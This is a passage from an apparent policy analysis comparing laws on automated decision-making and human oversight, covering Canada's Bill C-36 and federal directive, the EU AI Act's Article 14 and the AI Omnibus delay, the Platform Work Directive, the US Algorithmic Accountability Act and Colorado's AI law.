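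Bill C-36, which the government introduced in June 2026, omits those duties. It would still require an organisation to publish a general account of its automated decision systems, and to explain a prediction, recommendation or decision that significantly affects a person if that person asks. The law firm Gowling WLG summarises the relevant section under the heading "Explanation & human review", but other firms' summaries mention only the explanation. According to the Parliament of Canada, the bill was still at second reading in August, so the right is only a proposal.

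C-36 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. Its definition includes technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, as Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* notes, so a bank could not avoid the duty to explain by having a clerk approve each refusal. But the bank could still automate every refusal, as long as it explained each one. Quebec's law, in force since 2023, goes somewhat further by letting people put their case to an employee who can review the decision, though only when the processing was exclusively automated.

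C-27 and SB 7 suggest that an individual right can survive when broader duties fail. That may be why a government that wants to pass something would start with the right to an explanation. However, two cases are too few to establish a rule, and C-36 may fail too.

### The case for collective instruments

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argued in *Beyond the Individual* (2021) that AI can harm society even when no individual has good grounds for complaint. She distinguished harm to individuals and groups from harm to interests that everyone shares, such as democracy and the rule of law. People may not know that a system has affected them, or the effect on each may be too small to take to court. Some may benefit from a system that damages a shared interest, like a borrower who gets a loan in seconds and has no reason to complain that loan officers are disappearing.

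Smuha looked to environmental law for remedies. She proposed mandatory impact assessments with public input, as well as independent monitoring of AI's effects on society. She also wanted people to have rights to information, participation and access to courts without having to prove personal harm. These are still rights, but a person could use them to defend a shared interest.

Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reached a similar conclusion in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argued that data is valuable to companies mainly because it reveals things about other people who share some characteristic with the person it came from. If thousands of borrowers let a lender analyse their repayment records, the lender may use the resulting model to refuse a loan to someone who never agreed to the analysis. Giving each borrower more control over her own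 records would not solve this, because her choice affects people who have no say in it. Viljoen therefore wanted democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate.

The practical objection is that nobody can bring these claims. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a credit agency that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and criminals. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to third parties could claim damages in federal court for the false flags. If an error in someone's own file isn't enough, a claim based on a general loss of influence over lending has little chance. Europe makes it easier for non-profit organisations to bring data-protection complaints, but these usually concern violations of individuals' rights. Even a lawsuit combining a thousand such complaints would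 not let a court consider how much of an industry's decision-making should be automated.

Legislatures can grant standing to sue, as they have for environmental groups under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on access to environmental information and justice. But an environmental group can often show that a measured quantity, such as the level of nitrogen dioxide in a city's air, exceeds a legal limit. Human influence has no agreed measure or limit. A court asked to protect human influence would have to invent the standard, and an agency would need both a standard and a budget.

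An individual right also protects a minority when the majority might be happy to automate decisions that mostly harm that minority. But under SB 947, a union can waive the entire law for its members if the agreement says so clearly and includes some other protection from algorithmic management. The union may well negotiate something better than a $500 penalty, but a member who disagrees loses the statutory protection.

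Collective instruments fit the structural problem better, but individual rights are much easier to use. The best designs probably need both, especially where an organisation can already represent the people affected. Employment is the obvious place to try this.

### Workers' representatives in the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. It requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and it lets the worker ask for an explanation and a review. Under SB 947, by contrast, software can remain the main basis for a dismissal.

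The directive also gives workers' representatives a role before anyone complains. The platform must tell them in detail about its automated systems and consult them when it plans to introduce or substantially change one. At least every two years, it must involve them in evaluating how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, changing the system or stopping its use. Representatives can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. They can also take part in legal proceedings to enforce the directive.

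This solves some of the problems in the loan example. A union can notice that a system slightly reduces everyone's hours, even if no courier would think it worth complaining about her own schedule. The union also has a continuing interest in the system, whereas a driver who wins his case may take his money and leave.

But consultation does not give representatives a veto. In Germany, by contrast, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The directive also gives representatives of genuinely self-employed workers a narrower role, mainly limited to data protection. Many couriers have no representative, so the platform must inform them directly. Each evaluation covers one platform, so it could miss the effect of several platforms adopting similar systems.

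Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company by itself, so a couriers' union in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for its parliament to pass a law before it can use most of these powers.

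## Putting duties on providers and deployers: human oversight in the EU AI Act

In practice, Article 22 of the GDPR has mostly helped people who learned of a decision and objected to it. The EU AI Act puts duties on companies before anyone complains. Together, these duties are supposed to ensure human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Some fall on the provider, which places the system on the market, and others on the deployer, which uses it in its work. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, as with hiring, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

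### From ethics guidelines to Article 14

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the duty through the policy papers that preceded the Act. The European Commission's 2018 AI strategy did not mention human oversight, but it said people should be able to retrace how a system reaches its decisions. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of academics, company representatives and campaigners appointed by the Commission, then developed the idea. The group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019, after more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

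"Human agency and oversight" was the first of the group's seven requirements. Agency meant that AI should help people make better-informed choices that fit their own goals, without manipulating them. Oversight could take three forms, which *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide, also lists:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene in the design and monitor the system while it runs.
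- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic and social effects, and can decide not to use it.

Human-in-command comes closest to addressing the structural concern, because it includes the choice of whether to hand a decision to software at all. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the group treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so a developer could make up for weak oversight with more testing.

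In its white paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed making human oversight compulsory only for high-risk systems. It gave examples of what this might involve. Only a human might be allowed to reject an application for social security, whereas software could reject a credit card application if a human could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button or be designed to stop in poor visibility. None of the examples involved the wider effects that the expert group had included under human-in-command.

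The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 14 of the proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could effectively oversee them, but did not require that a human make any decision to refuse benefits. In a policy plan from the same month, the Commission wrote that AI should never make decisions on its own in policing, migration or asylum, and that a doctor should have the final say on treatment, but Article 14 contains neither rule.

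Member states' governments proposed several changes to the oversight rules in 2022, and Parliament took up most of them, according to Griesel and Matschak. Parliament went further in June 2023, voting to require deployers to ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the resources to supervise the system effectively. The Commission's proposal had mainly required deployers to follow the provider's instructions. The final compromise requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, and replaces resources with "necessary support". Including authority is useful because a well-trained recruiter can achieve little if only her manager can overrule the software.

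Parliament also wanted to require providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Griesel and Matschak found that this requirement survived only in modified form, as part of a general duty to ensure that a company's own staff understand AI. Parliament also tried to add the environment to the interests that oversight protects, but failed.

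The final Act bans some AI practices. For high-risk uses, it regulates how people supervise the software but does not limit how many decisions the software makes.

### What the provider and deployer have to do

A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the law as of July 2026, the system must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, they would look roughly like this:

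- **Understand** what the system can and cannot do, and notice if it malfunctions, for instance by suddenly rejecting everyone with a foreign degree.
- **Resist automation bias**, or at least remain aware of the temptation to approve the ranking without reading the applications.
- **Interpret** the output correctly, such as by knowing whether a score of 80 is a probability or a percentile.
- **Override** the ranking, or decide not to use the system for a particular vacancy.
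- **Stop** the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The rule on automation bias is probably the weakest of these. The provider only has to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of the problem, so a warning on the screen might be enough even if the overseer then approves every ranking. Experiments on overseers cast doubt on whether awareness alone changes much.

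Under Article 26, the deployer's main duty is to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to suitable people. Griesel and Matschak point out that the law doesn't specify how many people this takes or whether a deployer can outsource the job. If an employer gives one recruiter a forty-hour week to oversee an AI system's ranking of 10,000 applicants, she has about 14 seconds for each. A court might well decide that this isn't effective oversight, but the law sets no minimum that rules it out.

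The deployer also depends on the provider's work. If the software does not show why it ranked someone last, a competent recruiter may not be able to tell whether the ranking was wrong. The provider must consider what training and experience its customers are likely to have, but Griesel and Matschak think a reasonable guess would satisfy this duty.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, has a more demanding definition of human oversight. It requires the *active involvement* of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (EDPS, 2025). An employer could arguably comply with the AI Act by having someone watch for malfunctions while the software rejects applicants by itself, because what matters under the Act is whether a person was able to step in. Those rejections would still be solely automated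 decisions under the GDPR, because no person took a meaningful part in them, so the employer would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires someone to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. The 2021 proposal already contained a two-person check, but governments obtained an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where separate verification is disproportionate under EU or national law. Since police and border authorities are the most obvious users, the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

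### Oversight as a product requirement

The EU addressed the concern that people were losing influence over important decisions by using its approach to the safety of toys, machinery and medical devices, rather than by specifying which decisions people must make. Under this approach, legislators set general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its product is presumed to comply. The manufacturer, or in some cases an outside assessor, checks the product before it goes on sale, and national authorities can later order it off the market.

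This gave the Commission a familiar procedure and a strong legal basis, since the EU has clear powers to harmonise product rules across its single market. An EU rule about how many loan applications a human must decide would have been much harder to justify. A design rule can also reach many deployers at once. If a provider adds a usable override function, thousands of employers get it, including those whose applicants never complain.

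But a product assessment covers only one system at a time. If every large employer in a country bought the same compliant software, the assessment would not cover the effect on the labour market. It would not even show how often recruiters at a single company disagreed with the software's ranking. The legislators replaced a question about institutions with one about whether a product has certain features, which is easier to answer but leaves out much of the original concern.

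Even the narrower question is hard to standardise. An engineer can test whether a saw's stop button works, but a recruiter's ability to oversee a ranking effectively depends on her workload, her training and how her manager reacts when she disagrees with it, none of which the provider controls. A standard could consist of a checklist, which would be cheap to apply but might reveal little about real oversight, or it could require trials with overseers, which would cost more and might not predict what happens at another employer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight also depends on the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include documentation, record-keeping and accuracy. For example, an overseer without adequate documentation may not know what a score means.

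In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Legally, the Act's requirements could still have applied without them, because standards are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways. But a manufacturer of regulated products that normally assesses its own products may keep doing so only if it applies standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise it may need an outside assessor, and governments had been slow to set up the bodies that approve and supervise assessors.

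The missing standards were a less serious problem for hiring and credit scoring, because the Act lets providers of those systems assess themselves even without a standard. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. Providers of hiring software would have been unsure how to comply, but the lack of standards would not have kept their products off the market.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

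The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It wanted the high-risk duties to start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they were not. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would otherwise have applied.

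| Rule | Earlier date | Date under the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
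| Ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The listed uses therefore got a 16-month delay and the regulated products a 12-month delay, even though the lack of standards and assessors was a bigger obstacle for products. Listed uses probably got the longer delay because their deadline was much closer.

The legislators left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but they let the Commission limit Article 14 and many other duties for certain products if sector law already gives equivalent protection. This power does not cover Article 26. The legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

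The AI Omnibus weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now only have to take measures to support it, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. EU legislators explained in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every company and was especially burdensome for small ones. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information website, lists this change but also claims that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force.

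This matters for human oversight because Parliament's demand for awareness of automation bias had partly ended up in the literacy duty. Until December 2027, that duty is also the only general one in the Act that requires employers to prepare their staff to supervise a hiring system.

### Two identical hiring systems

The high-risk duties are not retroactive, so the delay will have effects long after December 2027. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell private employers identical software that ranks job applicants. Alder sells its first copy on 1 November 2027, and Birch sells its first on 1 January 2028.

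Birch must design its system for human oversight, document it and complete a conformity assessment before the first sale. Its customers must assign oversight to competent people. Alder and its customers have none of these duties. Alder keeps its exemption when it sells the same model to new customers, because the exemption depends on when the first copy of that type and model went on the market. An employer that buys Alder's software in 2031 would not need an overseer under the AI Act, but a competitor that buys Birch's would, and someone who applied to both would probably not know this.

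Alder loses the exemption if it significantly changes the software's design. Many software companies release frequent updates, so some exemptions may not last long. But it is unclear how much a company can change before it has to comply. In the preamble, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", whereas in the article itself it lasts until the design changes significantly. A regulator could decide either way on whether retraining the model on new applications ends the exemption. The rule also gives Alder a reason to avoid major improvements, which might include a better way for recruiters to override the ranking.

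If the software is intended for public authorities, both systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption removes the duties that would have applied before anyone complained, but the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still give applicants some protection because they also apply to Alder's private customers.

*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported similar concerns from people involved in the legislation. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system marketed before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies would have an incentive to release their riskiest systems early, because those systems carry the most obligations.

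The original Act already exempted older systems, but the AI Omnibus gave companies another 16 months to put exempt systems on the market. This could matter a lot while many employers are adopting AI. It is unclear whether companies will rush to do so, since large employers' lawyers may insist on compliant products anyway.

### The arguments over the delay

In the preamble, the European Union justified the delay by citing missing standards and guidance, and national authorities that were not yet in place. Keeping the old date would have risked much higher compliance costs and different interpretations of the rules across countries. This argument is serious because if providers do not know what effective oversight means and no authority is ready to check, many will probably produce documents that describe an overseer and change little else.

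Soares reported that industry groups also argued that makers of products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices, should not have to comply with the AI Act as well. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, accepted that overlapping rules can be hard to manage, but warned that moving AI requirements into sector laws could delay standards in those sectors and amount to deregulation.

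EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations, argued that the Commission should have dealt with the lack of readiness through guidance, compliance tools and more resources for authorities. The organisations also criticised the exception for machinery, because machinery law was not written to deal with problems like worker surveillance. They said the Commission had relied too much on meetings with industry and had not produced a robust impact assessment. Soares cited two campaign groups' finding that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Business groups therefore seem to have had more access, but the companies could still have been right about the standards.

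The groups' most important objection is that companies have learned they can attack a duty after its adoption but before it applies. The AI Omnibus does little to prevent a repeat. The legislators wrote only in the preamble that the Commission *should* have standards and other support in place in time. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies can make the same case for another delay, and providers that prepared early will have borne costs that their competitors avoided. However, because the dates are fixed, another delay would require new legislation.

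### Why the bans came first

The two bans moved much faster than the human-oversight duty. Neither was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, but Parliament and the Council both supported a ban on nudification tools by early April 2026, and it applied eight months later. For hiring systems, the oversight duty will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's original proposal, if the current date holds.

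The ban on intimate imagery covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A provider may not market a system intended to produce such material. It also may not market a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make such material. The ban on child sexual abuse material works similarly but does not depend on consent. Violating either ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

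The bans had political advantages because the practice had identifiable victims and hardly any company wanted to defend it in public. Even so, EDRi and its partners thought legislators had rushed the bans, since the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

The bans also weaken the argument that legislators could not apply the oversight duty without standards. The company behind an image generator must decide for itself whether its filters and refusals are "reasonable and adequate", because no harmonised standard covers them either. According to Soares, researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe had complained that the drafts left unclear what would count as an effective safeguard. The legislators accepted this uncertainty for the bans but considered it a reason to postpone the human oversight duty.

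This difference is partly defensible. A provider can test its own filters by trying to generate prohibited images, but effective oversight depends on what thousands of customers do. The high-risk duties also cover eight broad areas, from education to migration, so mistakes in applying them could do much more harm.

The bans mostly deal with misuse, whereas the oversight duty affects how employers, lenders and public authorities hand over decisions to software. The duty is much easier to postpone because few people will be able to point to an injury caused by its starting in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

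## Regulating government's own systems or everyone's: Canada's directive and the US bill

The EU took more than three years to agree on the AI Act, but a government can move faster if it regulates only itself. On 1 April 2019, a Canadian directive took effect that requires federal departments to assess the risks of software that makes or supports decisions about people. Nine days later, three Democrats in the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required large companies to make similar assessments. Canadian departments have had to comply since 2020. The American bill has been introduced four times but has not become law.

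### How Canada acted without a new law

The Treasury Board is the committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the Canadian government spends money and runs its departments. It did not need Parliament's approval for the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* because an existing law, the Financial Administration Act, lets it issue directives that departments must follow. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who work on the directive, report in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that a department's most senior civil servant is accountable for the responsible use of automated systems, and that the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme must make sure each system complies. Sanctions range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on what an institution may do.

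Officials started drafting the directive in October 2017 and launched it in March 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. In between, they consulted academics and the privacy commissioner and held workshops with other departments, including one workshop with over 100 participants. Departments had until April 2020 to comply.

A directive is an instruction within the government, so someone whose visa application is refused generally can't sue a department just for ignoring the directive. The Treasury Board can also weaken or withdraw it without a vote in Parliament.

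The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if the software only summarises a file for the officer who decides, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having someone sign off on each result, which was the usual way around Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive doesn't cover software that only calculates a fee or applies an age limit set by law.

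### What each impact level requires

Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have a very high impact that is often permanent. The table shows the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

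| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Notice wherever the service is offered | Same, plus a published description of the system | Same as level III |
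| Explanation | General, published | Individual, if the person is refused | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Department's most senior civil servant | Treasury Board |

At levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

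The first row matters most for structural risk. Canada requires a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires that a person be *able* to intervene. Canada's rule is close to a reserved decision domain, a class of decisions that only humans may make. Bitar and colleagues warn that automation bias may undermine the rule.

### Working through an assessment

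The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers produce a raw score of up to 169 points, and the mitigation answers produce a separate score of up to 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

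Suppose a department wants software to screen applications for a disability benefit. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are real.

| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | 29 | 52 |
| Data | 32 | 55 |
| **Total** | **96** | **169** |

The raw score is 96 out of 169, or about 57%, which puts the system at level III. The department then answers the mitigation questions, which cover areas such as consultations, data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy. If it gets 61 of the 77 points (79%), nothing is deducted from the raw score. An official must make every final decision, and the department's most senior civil servant must approve the system.

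With 62 mitigation points (81%), the department can deduct 15% from the system's raw score. This lowers the score to 81.6, or about 48%, and moves the system down to level II. The software may then refuse applicants by itself, and under the 2023 text no senior official has to approve it. A single mitigation point therefore determines whether a human must decide these cases. The deduction can also move any other system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% down to level II.

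Rewarding a department for good safeguards makes some sense, since they should make wrongful refusals rarer. But an audit trail or a privacy review does not replace a human decision, and the formula treats them as if they could. The department also scores itself. If it doesn't know the answer to a question, it is supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option, so knowing less about a vendor's software can make the software look safer. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported similar criticism from a researcher, who thought that a questionnaire might be too limited for the purpose and that the score left room for interpretation.

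Like the AI Act's product assessments, the questionnaire covers one system at a time, so it would miss the combined effect if ten departments automated similar benefits.

### Exemptions

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which makes decisions about nearly every adult in the country, is exempt because its founding law gives it more independence. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is covered. National security systems are outside the directive too, but the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. The 2023 text also did not apply to officers who report to Parliament, such as the auditor general and the privacy commissioner.

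Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them. The scope guide explains this more clearly than the AI Act explains its own exemption for older systems. Upgrading what the software can analyse or using it on a different group of people counts as a significant modification. Security patches do not, and neither does retraining a model if it still works in much the same way.

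A department that can't meet a requirement can apply to a government technology board for an exception.

### Amendments and the June 2026 deadline

The Treasury Board originally had to review the directive every six months. This proved too frequent, and in 2023 the Board changed the interval to two years. It has amended the directive three times.

The April 2021 changes mainly clarified the text and strengthened the rules on transparency and quality. The directive still covered only services to the public, so a department could use software to screen job applicants without an assessment. In April 2023, after reports that departments were using AI in hiring, the Treasury Board extended the directive to decisions about federal employees. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) also required departments to publish the assessment and the experts'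 findings before launching a system. It added questions about why the department wanted to automate the decision at all, which is close to the necessity test in Article 22.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed defining unacceptable uses, having a senior official confirm in writing that each system complies, and having the secretariat publish an annual summary of these reports. It also suggested that officials consider AI's cumulative impacts on groups and communities, as well as risks to Canadian democracy. That suggestion contains the most explicitly structural language in the directive's history. The accompanying draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would also have required departments to record how often staff overrode a system. Such records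 could show whether the human at levels III and IV was really making the decision.

The Treasury Board adopted amendments on 24 June 2025. The government's summary mentions stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring. It doesn't mention any bans, so the language about cumulative impacts may have been dropped.

Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make systems developed or procured before 24 June 2025 comply with Canada's directive, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide by the technology company Button. There seems to be no public account of how many departments met the deadline.

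### Published assessments and systems in use

At one early point, the only published assessment came from the Treasury Board itself. Bitar and colleagues counted five by the third review in 2022. They attributed the low number to the pandemic and the exemption for older systems, and suggested that many institutions may not have heard of the directive. The total reached 18 in April 2024, and the World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, counted 22 that August.

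Independent research suggests that the Canadian government uses far more automated tools than its published assessments cover. Joanna Redden of Western University searched news reports, parliamentary documents and files obtained through access-to-information requests. She found 303 automated tools, 95% of them at federal agencies, according to WebJosh's *Ottawa has used AI in nearly 300 projects and initiatives*. That is about 288 federal tools, or 16 for every assessment published at the time.

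The true compliance rate is probably higher than one in sixteen. A spokesperson told CTV News that many of the tools, such as those that monitor nature, have no direct impact on individuals or businesses (*Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*). Others may predate April 2020 or belong to an exempt agency. But nobody outside the government can easily tell which of the missing assessments were required. In November 2025, Canada launched a public register of federal AI systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), which may eventually help.

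Compliance is also uneven. Nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department's systems, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The department told a parliamentary committee that it had not been found in breach and had received a perfect score in the government's internal management review (IRCC, *CIMM*, 2023). It processes more applications than most departments, so it should have more assessments, but much of the government still appears to have hardly used the tool.

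The directive is at the application stage of the five-stage scale. There is little sign of enforcement, since Bitar and colleagues reported that the secretariat had not disciplined anyone. A minister is unlikely to want to announce that a colleague's department broke the rules.

### The US Algorithmic Accountability Act

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first version of the US bill in April 2019. It would have covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, companies holding data on over a million people or devices, and data brokers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would have had two years to write rules requiring these companies to assess high-risk automated systems for problems such as inaccuracy and bias, and to fix what they found where reasonable. Companies could have kept the results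 private.

The sponsors rewrote the bill in 2022. The new version covered "critical decisions" in areas such as employment, lending, housing, education and health care, including decisions that software supports but does not make. It would also have covered firms that sell decision software to large companies, with a much lower revenue threshold of $5 million. Companies would have sent the FTC annual summaries of their assessments, and the FTC would have published an overall report and a searchable public database. The FTC would also have gained a Bureau of Technology and 75 additional staff to do this work.

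The 2022 version of the bill would have required a company introducing a new system to evaluate the process it replaced, including that process's known shortcomings and the expected benefits of the change. This requirement is particularly relevant to structural risk because records from thousands of companies might have shown where software was taking over decisions and whether the old process had been any worse.

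Consumer and civil-rights groups supported the bill. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, objected in 2019 that the bill held algorithms to a higher standard than people. It argued that if a biased loan officer can do as much damage as biased software, the law should cover high-risk decisions regardless of who makes them. This is a fair criticism of an anti-discrimination rule, but it has less force against a rule aimed at structural risk, because one loan officer's prejudice does not affect every branch at once, as biased software can.

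The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2023 and 2025 with much the same content. Each time, it went to the House and Senate commerce committees. The first three versions expired there without a committee vote, and the fourth had not received one by the end of 2025. It will also expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

The idea of requiring impact assessments got further as part of a general privacy bill, which the House commerce committee approved 53–2 in July 2022. The bill would have required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms and send the results to the FTC. The full House never voted on it, largely because of a dispute over whether it should override stronger state laws such as California's. Many Republicans evidently accepted impact assessments when they came with something both parties wanted.

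### AIDA, Canada's own failed bill

Comparing the directive with the American bill doesn't show whether the difference comes from the countries or the measures. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) helps separate these explanations because it was an attempt to regulate private AI in the country that already had the directive.

AIDA was the AI part of Bill C-27, introduced in 2022. Companies would have had to assess whether their AI systems were "high-impact" and, if so, reduce and monitor the risks. Federal institutions were exempt. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether it covered them. Critics also complained that the government had consulted few people before introducing it. The minister proposed extensive amendments in late 2023, but C-27 died in committee when the government ended the parliamentary session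 in January 2025.

Arnold and colleagues think the trouble over AIDA helps explain why the government later chose to legislate on privacy alone, in Bill C-36. Until there is a law, developers of advanced generative AI in Canada have only a voluntary code from 2023.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's legislature approved such duties in an AI law signed in May 2024. The law required companies that use high-risk AI in areas like hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most would have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and people affected by an adverse decision could appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

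Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision in spring 2025. In a special session that August, they gave up on a compromise and postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump singled out the law in an executive order against state AI regulation.

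Colorado legislators appear to have replaced the 2024 law in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law seems to keep notices, explanations and human review for people who receive an adverse decision, but to drop the impact assessments and the general duty of care. Anyone relying on this should check the current statute. If this account is right, no company had to complete an assessment under the 2024 law, and Colorado has followed California in keeping the individual rights and dropping the broader duties.

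### Which explanation fits

Party control explains surprisingly little. The Algorithmic Accountability Act has failed, or so far made no progress, under almost every combination.

| Version | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
| 2022 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2023 | Republican | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2025 | Republican | Republican | Republican |

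Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House in 2022 and did not bring their colleagues' bill to a vote in committee. Most bills fail, so this is not strong evidence of opposition, but it shows that a friendly majority was not enough. In Canada, the Liberals both issued the directive and failed to pass AIDA, although they had a majority when they issued the directive in 2019 and not when they introduced AIDA in 2022. Democrats held Colorado's legislature and governorship both when the state passed its law and when it postponed it.

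The executive route made the Canadian directive quicker to adopt. The United States has also used this route. In March 2024 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to assess AI uses that affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced that order in April 2025 but kept impact assessments for "high-impact" uses, so the requirement outlasted a change of party. The executive branch could therefore impose on federal agencies roughly what Congress would not impose on companies.

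But the executive route is hard to separate from the choice of target, because a government can usually order its own departments to do something without new legislation and can't do the same to private companies. Laws about the public sector are the best test, since they take the slower route of legislation but have the easier target. Arnold and colleagues report two examples from Canadian provinces. Ontario passed a law in 2024 that lets the government set requirements for AI in public bodies, and Alberta has rules on automated decisions by public bodies. So legislatures do pass these measures when the target is the state. Ontario's law had the further advantage of leaving most of the detail to regulations that the province has yet to publish, so there was little to oppose.

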